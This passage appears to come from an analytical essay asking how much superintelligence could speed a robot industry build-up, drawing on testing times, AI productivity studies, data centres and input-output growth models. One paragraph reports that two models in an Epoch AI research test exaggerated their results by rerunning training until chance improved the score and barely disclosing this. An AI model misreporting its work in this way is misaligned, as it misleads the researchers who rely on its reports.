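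Insilico has also used its faster discovery to develop more drugs. By July 2026 it had chosen 31 candidates, 13 of which had clearance for human trials, but only rentosertib had reached Phase 3. So far, AI has done more to increase the number of drugs entering testing than to speed any one drug through it.

### Endurance tests for robots

A robot maker can test its product far more freely than a vaccine company can. It can run prototypes until they break, take them apart and change the design without endangering a patient. Robots that work near people need safety tests, but engineers can use dummies for the dangerous tests. Much of the control software can also run in simulation, thousands of times faster than in a real factory.

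Running many prototypes at once saves time when failures occur at random. If the failure rate is constant, hours on different robots can simply be added together. To show with confidence C that robots run for an average of at least M hours between failures, engineers need a total running time without any failure of

hours = M × ln(1 / (1 − C))

For an average of 10,000 hours and 90% confidence, this comes to about 23,000 hours. One robot would need more than two and a half years, but 100 robots would need less than ten days.

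Wear, however, depends on how long each robot has run. In that ten-day test, no robot runs for more than about 230 hours, so a gear that wears out after 3,000 hours would pass. Adding robots wouldn't reveal the wear any sooner, just as adding volunteers to the vaccine trial made infections accumulate faster but didn't make side effects appear earlier.

Engineers can speed up wear by testing parts under harsher conditions. Makers of the compact gears used in robot joints typically rate their bearings for at least 7,000 hours, or almost ten months of continuous running. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts a 7,000-hour test to an eighth of the time, or about 36 days. Heat similarly speeds up the aging of electronics. A standard test for car chips lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at temperatures that can reach 125°C or more. Under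 common assumptions, six weeks at 125°C are equivalent to about nine years at 55°C.

This method is limited because too much load may make a gear's teeth skip or break, which reveals little about slow wear at normal loads. Heat may also damage a plastic part in a way that would never happen in use. A superintelligence could probably predict wear better than human engineers and choose more informative tests, but it would need measurements from real parts to check its models, especially for new materials and lubricants.

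Car makers combine these methods. They drive prototypes day and night over rough tracks to reproduce many years of ordinary use within months. They also avoid waiting for winter by testing cars in refrigerated chambers or sending them to New Zealand in July. These tests still miss some faults. Takata's airbag inflators passed their tests, but years of heat and humidity made the propellant in some of them unstable, and they exploded when the airbags opened. Chemists knew the propellant was sensitive to moisture, so a superintelligence might have foreseen the danger.

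Qualifying a production line can be quick if the line works. The car industry's usual approval procedure for a supplier's parts requires a production run of one to eight hours and at least 300 parts, unless the customer agrees otherwise. Engineers measure the parts and check that the process stays within its limits. The long delays come from failed attempts, as at the Mesquite shell plant, or from commissioning, as with the lifters on Tesla's line in California. Better engineering could prevent many of these failures.

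There is little endurance data on humanoid robots so far. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours during an eleven-month deployment at a BMW plant. A single robot running continuously would reach that total in 52 days. The forearm failed most often, and the company redesigned its electronics for the next model. The deployment was also a software trial, so eleven months is a poor estimate of the minimum testing time.

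For a robot, three rounds of 36-day gear tests would take about 108 days if redesigns and replacement parts were instant. That is about half of the 7.2 months that a fivefold speedup would allow for a three-year ramp. Most of the testing could overlap with refitting the factory, much as Moderna prepared its factories during the trials, at the risk that a failed test would require new tooling.

A company could also start selling robots before the tests finished and repair them later. Buyers might accept this if, as Kokotajlo suggests, even a robot that wears out after a year would be useful. But a faster ramp makes faults that appear late more expensive. If a plant makes 100,000 robots a month and a gear fails after 3,000 hours of continuous work, the first failures appear after about four months, when 400,000 robots have the same gear. At a tenth of that production rate, only 40,000 would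 need repair.

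## Measured speedups from AI in 2025 and 2026

AI shortened the discovery stage of rentosertib much more than it shortened the whole project. Software offers far more data on this pattern, because developers adopted AI early and most of their work leaves a timestamped record.

### From code to finished software

Developers save related changes to their code as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Later, they package a version of the project for users as a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI tools at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

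The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code under the developer's supervision; and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

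| Stage | Output with autocomplete | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Some of the extra releases may come from developers working on more projects at once, which would not make any one project finish sooner.

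People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted two non-AI products. Their activity jumped and then fell back, leaving no lasting gain from a paid GitHub subscription but a 23% gain from Docker, a tool for packaging software. Supervised agents raised commits by 109%, and the gain lasted for the 30 weeks of the study.

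Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If human effort stays the same and the previous stage produces A times as much, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. As A grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the factor approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. An unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by about 59%, and releases, four stages later, by only about 9%.

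This ceiling resembles the one in the formula for a partial speedup and applies to a tool that helps only with writing code. Autocomplete seems to have reached it already, since it raised releases by about 10%. Agents did better than the model predicts because they also help with later stages. The model is crude because it uses the same two values at every stage, but it shows how a huge gain at the start of a process can nearly disappear by the end.

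The gain shrank again when the software reached users. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been of poor quality, or users may have needed longer to find them.

### A company that doubled its output

The experience of one medium-sized software company seems to contradict these results. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

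Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. Because developers began using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after they started, adjusting for changes in output among developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes that they couldn't attribute to AI. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither gain was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

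The two studies mostly agree when compared on the same measure. Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain at the pull-request stage, a factor of 2.5. The study by He and colleagues did not measure releases, so the doubling it found at the company may also have shrunk by the time software reached customers.

The company also relieved a bottleneck at the next stage, human review, by giving much of the checking to AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

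The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. This is encouraging for forecasters who expect AI to take over inspection and approval in factories, although developers mainly reverse changes when someone quickly notices a fault. Code that is hard to maintain could cause trouble years later, much as a robot's gear could pass a short test and then wear out. Factory mistakes are also harder to correct, because engineers can't fix a badly cut die in minutes the way they can restore old code.

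In a study by He and colleagues, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use. They link this growth to accumulated use, but they couldn't separate it from the effect of better AI models released during the same months. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from supervised agents followed the release of better models more closely than they followed developers' experience. If gains depend mainly on better models, a superintelligence might deliver most of its benefit immediately. If organisations instead need nine months to adapt, that alone would take longer than a three-year ramp sped up fivefold, which would last 7.2 months.

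AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. AI might likewise help more with planning a new factory line than with refitting a plant full of old, poorly documented equipment.

These studies can't show the maximum speedup from superintelligence, because today's AI systems are much weaker and work inside organisations built for people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer blames the lost gains on workflows designed before AI. A superintelligence could write, review, test and publish software. That might remove nearly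 every bottleneck in a software company, where most delays come from people thinking, but a factory would still have to wait for its machines.

### Doing research with fewer experiments

Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to need much less practical experience than a human company. The most direct test of this idea so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how much computing time models and human experts needed for their experiments in AI research.

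Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The participant, human or AI, designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same AI system did all the programming. This separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip and ran one experiment at a time. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

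The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because the experiments ran one after another, the model reached the same result in less than half the experimental time. A faster climb to full production would require something close to this, but it would not be enough by itself. If the 18 months between Willow Run's first bomber and its peak rate had consisted entirely of such experiments, a factor of 2.3 would have cut them to about 8 months, and the whole 37-month ramp would have been only 1.4 times faster.

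Models' efficiency at reaching a good answer has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for six more months, the factor would exceed nine, close to the tenfold head start discussed for the learning curve. But the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Extra thinking may replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, spend more time reasoning between experiments. It then often wrote down predictions and decided in advance which results would make it stop a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range included no gain. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score would match the previous one and the best accuracy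 that random variation allows. If a superintelligence closed most of the remaining gap, it could skip many experiments with predictable results and run the uncertain ones instead.

However, the tasks were unusually convenient, because scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes and involved little random variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The fall was not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the experts, who had worked with the scores visible. Still, factory work is often more like the tasks with hidden scoring. Engineers can count defective gears at the end of a shift, but they may not know for months which gear design lasts longest.

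The human experts also judged random variation better. The strongest ones measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. A production line manager who made the same mistake might keep changing the process in response to ordinary variation and slow the ramp.

AI has also outperformed humans on other tests with clear scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

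Inventing a new method has been much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human technique, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but its method made training slower. Adjusted for that slowdown, the figure was 15%, mostly from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

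Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this in their reports only in passing or not at all. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data did better but didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

Epoch AI's test used older models than Opus 5.5, which explains some of the difference between these results. Epoch AI also chose the human technique after it had been published as a success, and another human team with the same computing time might have failed too. But Jaffe and Sherburn found the same weakness in their own data. None of the 540 solutions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature, and most combined or adjusted known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything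 new on these tasks either.

For a production ramp, the evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that AI needs fewer trials on tasks with a clear goal and quick feedback, such as adjusting a welding robot until it makes good welds. Designing a robot joint that doesn't need a scarce gear is closer to Epoch AI's test, and for that kind of task the evidence so far is against AI needing fewer trials. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly objects that most tests of AI researchers cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

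### Building data centres

The data centre boom is a test of how much AI speeds up construction. The companies with the strongest AI systems want more computing power as soon as possible and have enormous budgets, so they have a strong reason to use AI wherever it would save time.

The best-known record is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that it was running with 100,000 Nvidia chips. xAI says the build took 122 days, so work began in early May if that period ended with the announcement. The company says it doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

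Grid power took much longer. The local utility could supply only part of the power at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. Environmental groups objected that it was running them without air-pollution permits. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power company, approved a 150-megawatt supply in November 2024. The substation that delivered it opened in May 2025, about a year after work began.

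xAI says that it had been told to expect the project to take 24 months. Against that figure, four months is six times faster, but the year until the full grid supply arrived is only twice as fast. The six-fold gain supports the view that ordinary schedules contain a lot of slack. It came from human managers in 2024, however, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now, so it says little about what AI adds. They also started with an existing building and found a temporary substitute for the slowest step.

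New sites take longer. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 on a data centre that OpenAI uses, and the first racks of Nvidia's new chips arrived about a year later. Like xAI, Crusoe planned to generate some of the power on site.

Many projects now wait for equipment. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that a new power line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks. Manufacturers of large gas turbines were offering delivery dates near the end of the decade.

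These shortages persisted in late 2026. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and some will never go ahead. The IEA still expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030.

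Chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, shows how a shortage can persist while supply grows quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which dominates this work for AI chips, more than doubled its capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. Demand grew too, so customers still had to wait.

Some of the waiting comes from human decisions. Turbine makers lost money when a boom collapsed in the early 2000s and were slow to expand this time because they feared another collapse. Guaranteed orders could have persuaded them to start sooner. Many developers also apply for grid connections at several sites and build at only one, which makes the queue longer than real demand warrants. A superintelligence that coordinated developers, utilities and suppliers could remove much of this delay. The AI companies control few of these decisions, so the current boom does not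 test that kind of coordination.

So far, money and good AI inside one company have not been enough to avoid the queues. A robot build-up might face shorter waits for power, because a converted car factory already has a grid connection and needs much less electricity than a large data centre. The build-up would still compete with data centres for chips, memory and electrical equipment, especially if AI companies were expanding at the same time.

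### Planning a factory

Car makers already use software to plan factories in detail before changing anything on the floor. BMW has built digital copies of its plants, partly from 3D scans, and uses them to check whether a new model will pass through the production line without hitting anything. The company reported in 2025 that this check used to take almost four weeks, including weekends spent moving a real car through the line, and now takes three days. It expects virtual planning to cut the cost of production planning by up to 30%.

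The collision check is about nine times faster, but it saves less than a month, or about 2% of a 36-month ramp, and only if nothing else would have delayed the line. These are the company's own figures, and much of the gain comes from scanning and simulation that don't depend on advanced AI. Finding collisions early may be the larger benefit. If a car body doesn't fit through a paint tank, engineers can move the tank in a computer model in minutes, while moving a real one could stop the plant for weeks.

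## Three other ways to estimate a robot build-up

A faster check on one production line, like BMW's, doesn't show how fast a whole industry could grow. Forecasters have estimated industry-wide growth in three ways without dividing a wartime ramp by five. They have looked at how fast output rose after past surges in demand, how far ordinary workers and firms fall short of the best, and official records of what every industry buys from every other. These estimates differ widely in how much good planning they already include, so applying a speedup factor of five is easier to defend for some than for others.

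### Growth after a surge in demand

Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so demand for them is almost unlimited and money is no constraint, and that human managers run the expansion. To estimate its pace, they compare how fast the output of six products grew before and after a sudden surge in demand. The table adds the doubling times that follow from their growth factors.

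| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | None | 5 months |
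| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | None | 16 months |

In the cases considered most comparable to robots, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. That range excludes rubber, which did much better, and drones, which did worse.

The doubling times show a larger effect. American fighter output doubled 4.6 times faster after the surge than before it. A forecaster who starts from slow peacetime growth could therefore get most of a fivefold speedup from demand alone, without superintelligence. Applying the same speedup to the wartime rate is much more ambitious, because fighter output would have had to double every seven weeks.

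Denain and Rivière apply the same acceleration to today's robots. Companies made about 570,000 robotic arms, 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) and 16 million drones in 2025. Output of these robots has been doubling every three to eight years, and after a surge in demand it might double every 10 to 16 months. Multiplying each trend by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives a slightly wider range of 8 to 20 months.

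Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that growth slows before the surge, which they place at the end of 2027, when companies would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of accelerated growth would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year, which would require output to double every five to seven months.

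A speedup factor of five would cut the doubling time to two or three months for established robots and four to six weeks for humanoids, far faster than anything in the table.

### Gears and factories

Past growth rates don't show which parts would run short, so Denain and Rivière also counted components. Their typical humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, which are two kinds of precision gear. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. If all of them went into humanoids, companies could make 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

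On current plans, reducer makers should at least quadruple their output by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a surge in demand, and their forecast depends heavily on this judgement. If most of that increase came in the three years after the surge, output would have to double or triple every year, roughly as fast as wartime fighter production.

To estimate factory space, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility Robotics. It makes perhaps 150 to 500 robots a year, and Agility is aiming for 10,000. They assume that RoboFab will reach 60% of the target, which would mean making about as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars. At that output per square foot, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab would have to raise its output at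 least 12-fold to confirm the assumption, but the comparison with car plants makes it reasonable.

New factories would take at least 6 to 9 months to build, so much of 2028 would be spent creating capacity. For the end of 2030, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual success, especially with reducers. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, one year of superintelligence brings production to 12 million robots a year, which slightly exceeds their plausible range in a third of the time. This speedup is close to Alexander's factor of three, though the scenario's robots may include simpler kinds.

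Dividing the whole three years by five leaves 7.2 months. By then, even a company that broke ground in China on the first day would only just be opening its first factory. Reducer makers would also need to have grown at least tenfold. The multiplier therefore holds only if superintelligence also speeds up construction and the expansion of suppliers.

Once the first factories are open, output can in principle double in less time than it takes to build a factory. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a critic objected that mines take years to build. A co-author (Davidson or Hadshar) replied that a mine that takes three years to build need not limit robots to one doubling every three years, because builders could create eight times as much mining capacity in each three-year cycle.

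The same applies to robot factories, but it requires starting a huge amount of construction in advance. If a factory takes seven and a half months to build and capacity doubles every 13 months, the factories under construction need about half as much capacity as those already working. If capacity instead doubles five times as fast, they need more than six times as much. The rest of the economy could provide enough builders and machines while the robot industry was small, but probably not once it was large.

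### Tenfold output from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. They get this figure by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | Differences between workers in the same job |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Differences between firms |
| More manual workers | About 2 | Office workers moving to manual jobs |

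The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

For workers, they cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which someone one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the mean. At three standard deviations, the figure would be 1.6. About one worker in 740 reaches that level if output follows a normal distribution. A similar study gives 1.9 for the same level. To double output, AI would therefore have to make the average worker about as good as an exceptional one. Part of an exceptional worker's advantage comes from strength, dexterity and practice, which spoken instructions can't fully replace. A critic objected that the distribution may not be normal. If a few workers are many times better than average, the possible gain is larger. A superintelligence might also find working methods that nobody uses yet.

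The threefold gain for organisations comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean was 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Other evidence suggests that better management would achieve much less. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, uses American data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. Only about a third of the spread comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could plausibly improve. Much of the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by only 10 to 15%.

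This comparison is somewhat unfair to Davidson and Hadshar, who look at firms around the 98th percentile. A superintelligence might also run a factory better than any human does. But a factor of three still looks high, and it overlaps with the gain from better workers, since some firms are more productive because they employ better people.

Davidson and Hadshar offer no evidence for the doubling of the manual workforce. Plenty of office workers could switch to manual work, but they would need machines to work with. Existing machines could run at night, but by the figures in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, running all equipment around the clock would raise the maximum growth rate of an automated economy by only about 40%.

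Even if the tenfold gain is right, it raises output without shortening the delay before production starts. Suppose a robot factory takes nine months to open and then makes 1,000 robots a month. With ten times the output, it makes 30,000 robots in the first year instead of 3,000, but it still has none after six months. If the delay is five times shorter and output stays the same, the factory has made 4,200 robots after six months but only 10,200 after a year. Whether higher output or an earlier start produces more robots therefore depends on the date a forecaster cares about.

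Davidson and Hadshar use a speedup factor elsewhere, to estimate how fast robots could reproduce. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, which suggests the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI control to shorten this by a factor of two to four. Multiplying their estimated gains for workers and organisations would give a factor of six, but they consider that aggressive because factories are slow to build, a reason that applies equally to a factor of five.

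The commenter who argued for a steeper learning curve guessed that growth would be two to four times slower than in *AI 2027*. The author who replied gave no figure but thought the two sides were not far apart. The author also pointed out that the estimate assumes an economy that reinvests all its output. Economies today reinvest only about 20%, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long, which would cancel a fivefold speedup.

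### How fast an economy can copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His method, which he explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The latest full set covers about 400 industries in 2017. Other official data cover the buildings and machines that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

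Binder keeps every industry's production methods as they were and replaces the workers with robots and computers. A robot costs $30,000 in his central case. If it does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. He then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything it made. That mix satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the output that other industries use up as materials and energy, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at a rate of g per year.

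For example, in a made-up economy with a single industry, each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy and wears out 8 cents of equipment, which leaves 42 cents for new equipment. If it takes 60 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, capacity grows by 0.42/0.60, or 0.7 per year, and doubles in about 12 months.

With the real data, the maximum growth rate is 0.56 per year at current operating hours, a doubling time of about 15 months. Running all equipment around the clock, except for maintenance and other necessary stops, raises the rate to 0.79 and cuts the doubling time to 10 to 11 months. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen that to 18 months. Their cost has so little effect because robots and data centres make up only about 2% of the fastest-growing economy's output.

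The model can also be used to test the objection about raw materials. If metal mines needed two or three times as much equipment, growth would hardly slow. Oil and gas extraction matters more, and if it needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries instead would grow at 0.45 per year, doubling about every 18 months.

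### From today's economy to the fastest one

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would be 17% of the fastest-growing economy, and construction would have to rise from 5% to almost 20%. Binder therefore built another model, with 71 sectors, to estimate how long the change would take.

In this model, an ideal planner decides at every moment where to invest. Households keep consuming as much as they do now, and everything else can go into growth. The best strategy is to first build up the industries that make machines, metals and buildings, then turn to other goods. Machinery and metal output double within months because they start so small. Energy takes much longer because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment. Binder uses energy to track the whole economy, since every industry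 needs it.

| Conditions | Energy output doubles | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Current operating hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Around the clock, no construction delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, half-year delay | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |

The half-year delay is the average time between using resources for a building or machine and having it ready for work. It corresponds to a project of about a year, because builders use some materials at the start and some at the end.

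The model helps to show how long a build-up would take even with perfect coordination. Its planner never orders the wrong machine, hoards steel or argues about whose programme to cut, so it is a better guide to the limits of allocation than the wartime Controlled Materials Plan. With 2017 techniques, even the best possible investment plan takes 2.4 years to double energy output if new equipment is ready immediately, and about four years with realistic delays. Dividing four years by five gives about 10 months, and no superintelligence could reach that just by allocating resources better.

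More money wouldn't help much either. If the economy can invest half of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years instead of 4.1. Investing more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the limit is then how fast the industries that make equipment can expand.

This schedule is hard to reconcile with tenfold physical output within a few years. If each product still needs about as much energy as it does now, ten times the output needs nearly ten times the energy, which Binder's planner would take seven or eight years to supply. Better-run factories would waste less energy, but probably not enough less to make tenfold output possible within a few years.

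The schedule is less of a problem for forecasts of robot numbers, because robots are a small part of the economy. With round-the-clock operation and no construction delays, more than 20 million robots are at work in the model after about four years, and hundreds of millions after eight. But the model treats robot manufacturing as a single industry that makes a $30,000 product, so it can't capture a shortage of reducers.

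### Reusing what already exists

*AI 2027* predicts that converting car factories will save time. Binder tested a more general version of this idea by letting the planner take apart any existing building or machine and reuse its components. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the components' value, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

One reason is that most existing equipment makes things that people still need. Much of the rest of the country's roughly $50 trillion in buildings and equipment is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for making machines. The planner also gained almost nothing when households put off buying durable goods such as cars, a rough equivalent of the wartime halt to civilian car production.

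This weakens the case for conversion as a way to speed up the whole economy, but it doesn't refute *AI 2027*. Converting a tenth of America's car plants could bring the first million robots many months sooner while hardly changing the date when energy output doubles. The model also values a factory by its components, so it leaves out the advantage of having a building, a grid connection and experienced staff in one place.

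### When building time limits growth

Binder gives a simple equation for the effect of construction delays. Suppose capital would grow at a rate of r per year if new equipment were ready at once, but it takes L years to become ready. The equipment that starts work today was paid for out of the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. The actual growth rate g therefore satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

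The table applies this to an economy with r = 0.7 per year and a half-year delay.

| What improves fivefold | r | L | Doubling time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.5 years | 15.5 months | 1 |
| The delay | 0.7 | 0.1 years | 12.7 months | 1.2 |
| The productivity of capital | 3.5 | 0.5 years | 5.2 months | 3.0 |
| Both | 3.5 | 0.1 years | 3.1 months | 5 |

Faster construction alone speeds up growth only a little, because in this example the construction delay is short compared with the doubling time. More productive machines help much more, but the delay then cancels a larger share of the gain. Growth becomes five times faster only if construction speed and machine productivity both improve fivefold.

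The length of the delays is uncertain. Large transformers already take years to arrive, and Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the time to build a high-voltage line at seven to ten years or more, including permits and lawsuits. Binder assumes far shorter delays. He leaves out the time for permits and counts only the three months it takes to make a transformer, because the rest of the wait is time spent in a queue.

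Leaving out the queue makes sense in a model that already limits each industry to what its equipment can produce. But the model has 71 sectors, so transformers share one with many other products, and it treats that sector's capacity as interchangeable. A factory that makes other electrical goods can't easily switch to large transformers. Binder, posting as djbinder, acknowledged a similar problem with computer chips, where a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. He doubted that chips would hold back growth, because they need only a small share of all equipment and the economy could build extra capacity to make up for long delivery times. The planner in his model can build that capacity from the start, whereas a superintelligence would begin with today's queues.

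### Better techniques

Binder's planner can choose what to build but can't change the production methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows those methods to change, but only to ones that exist now or existed in the past. The economy then doubles every four to eight months instead of about every year.

Some of the gain comes from no longer needing offices, canteens and driver's cabs, and Binder is most confident about this part. Factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. The size of this gain is less certain because the AI model Claude estimated the limits on how cheap each kind of equipment can get, without basing them on measurements.

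Old production methods help as well. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, so a 1947 steelworks needed more labour but less equipment for each ton of steel than a modern one. With cheap robot labour, the older method can be better. Binder let the model choose among methods from five years between 1947 and 2017, for the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare. The results are less reliable for complicated products, which have changed more over time.

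Together, these changes make growth roughly twice as fast. A fivefold speedup would mean doubling about every two and a half months, but Binder concludes that existing and historical methods can't bring the doubling time much below his estimate of four to eight months. Some physical steps are also hard to shorten, such as curing furnace linings and fine-tuning a new chip factory.

New technology could speed up a build-up further, and Binder planned a fourth part to estimate by how much. He expects AI systems would transform production within a few doublings, so a model with fixed techniques describes the first years of a build-up better than the later ones. Some redesigns might need no new science. A commenter with an engineering background argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is five times smaller, and calculated that a miniature machine shop could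 copy itself in about five weeks. Once there were enough copies, they could make full-sized machines. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and the calculation is much cruder than Binder's, but it shows how a superintelligence might beat the ideal planner by changing the machines.
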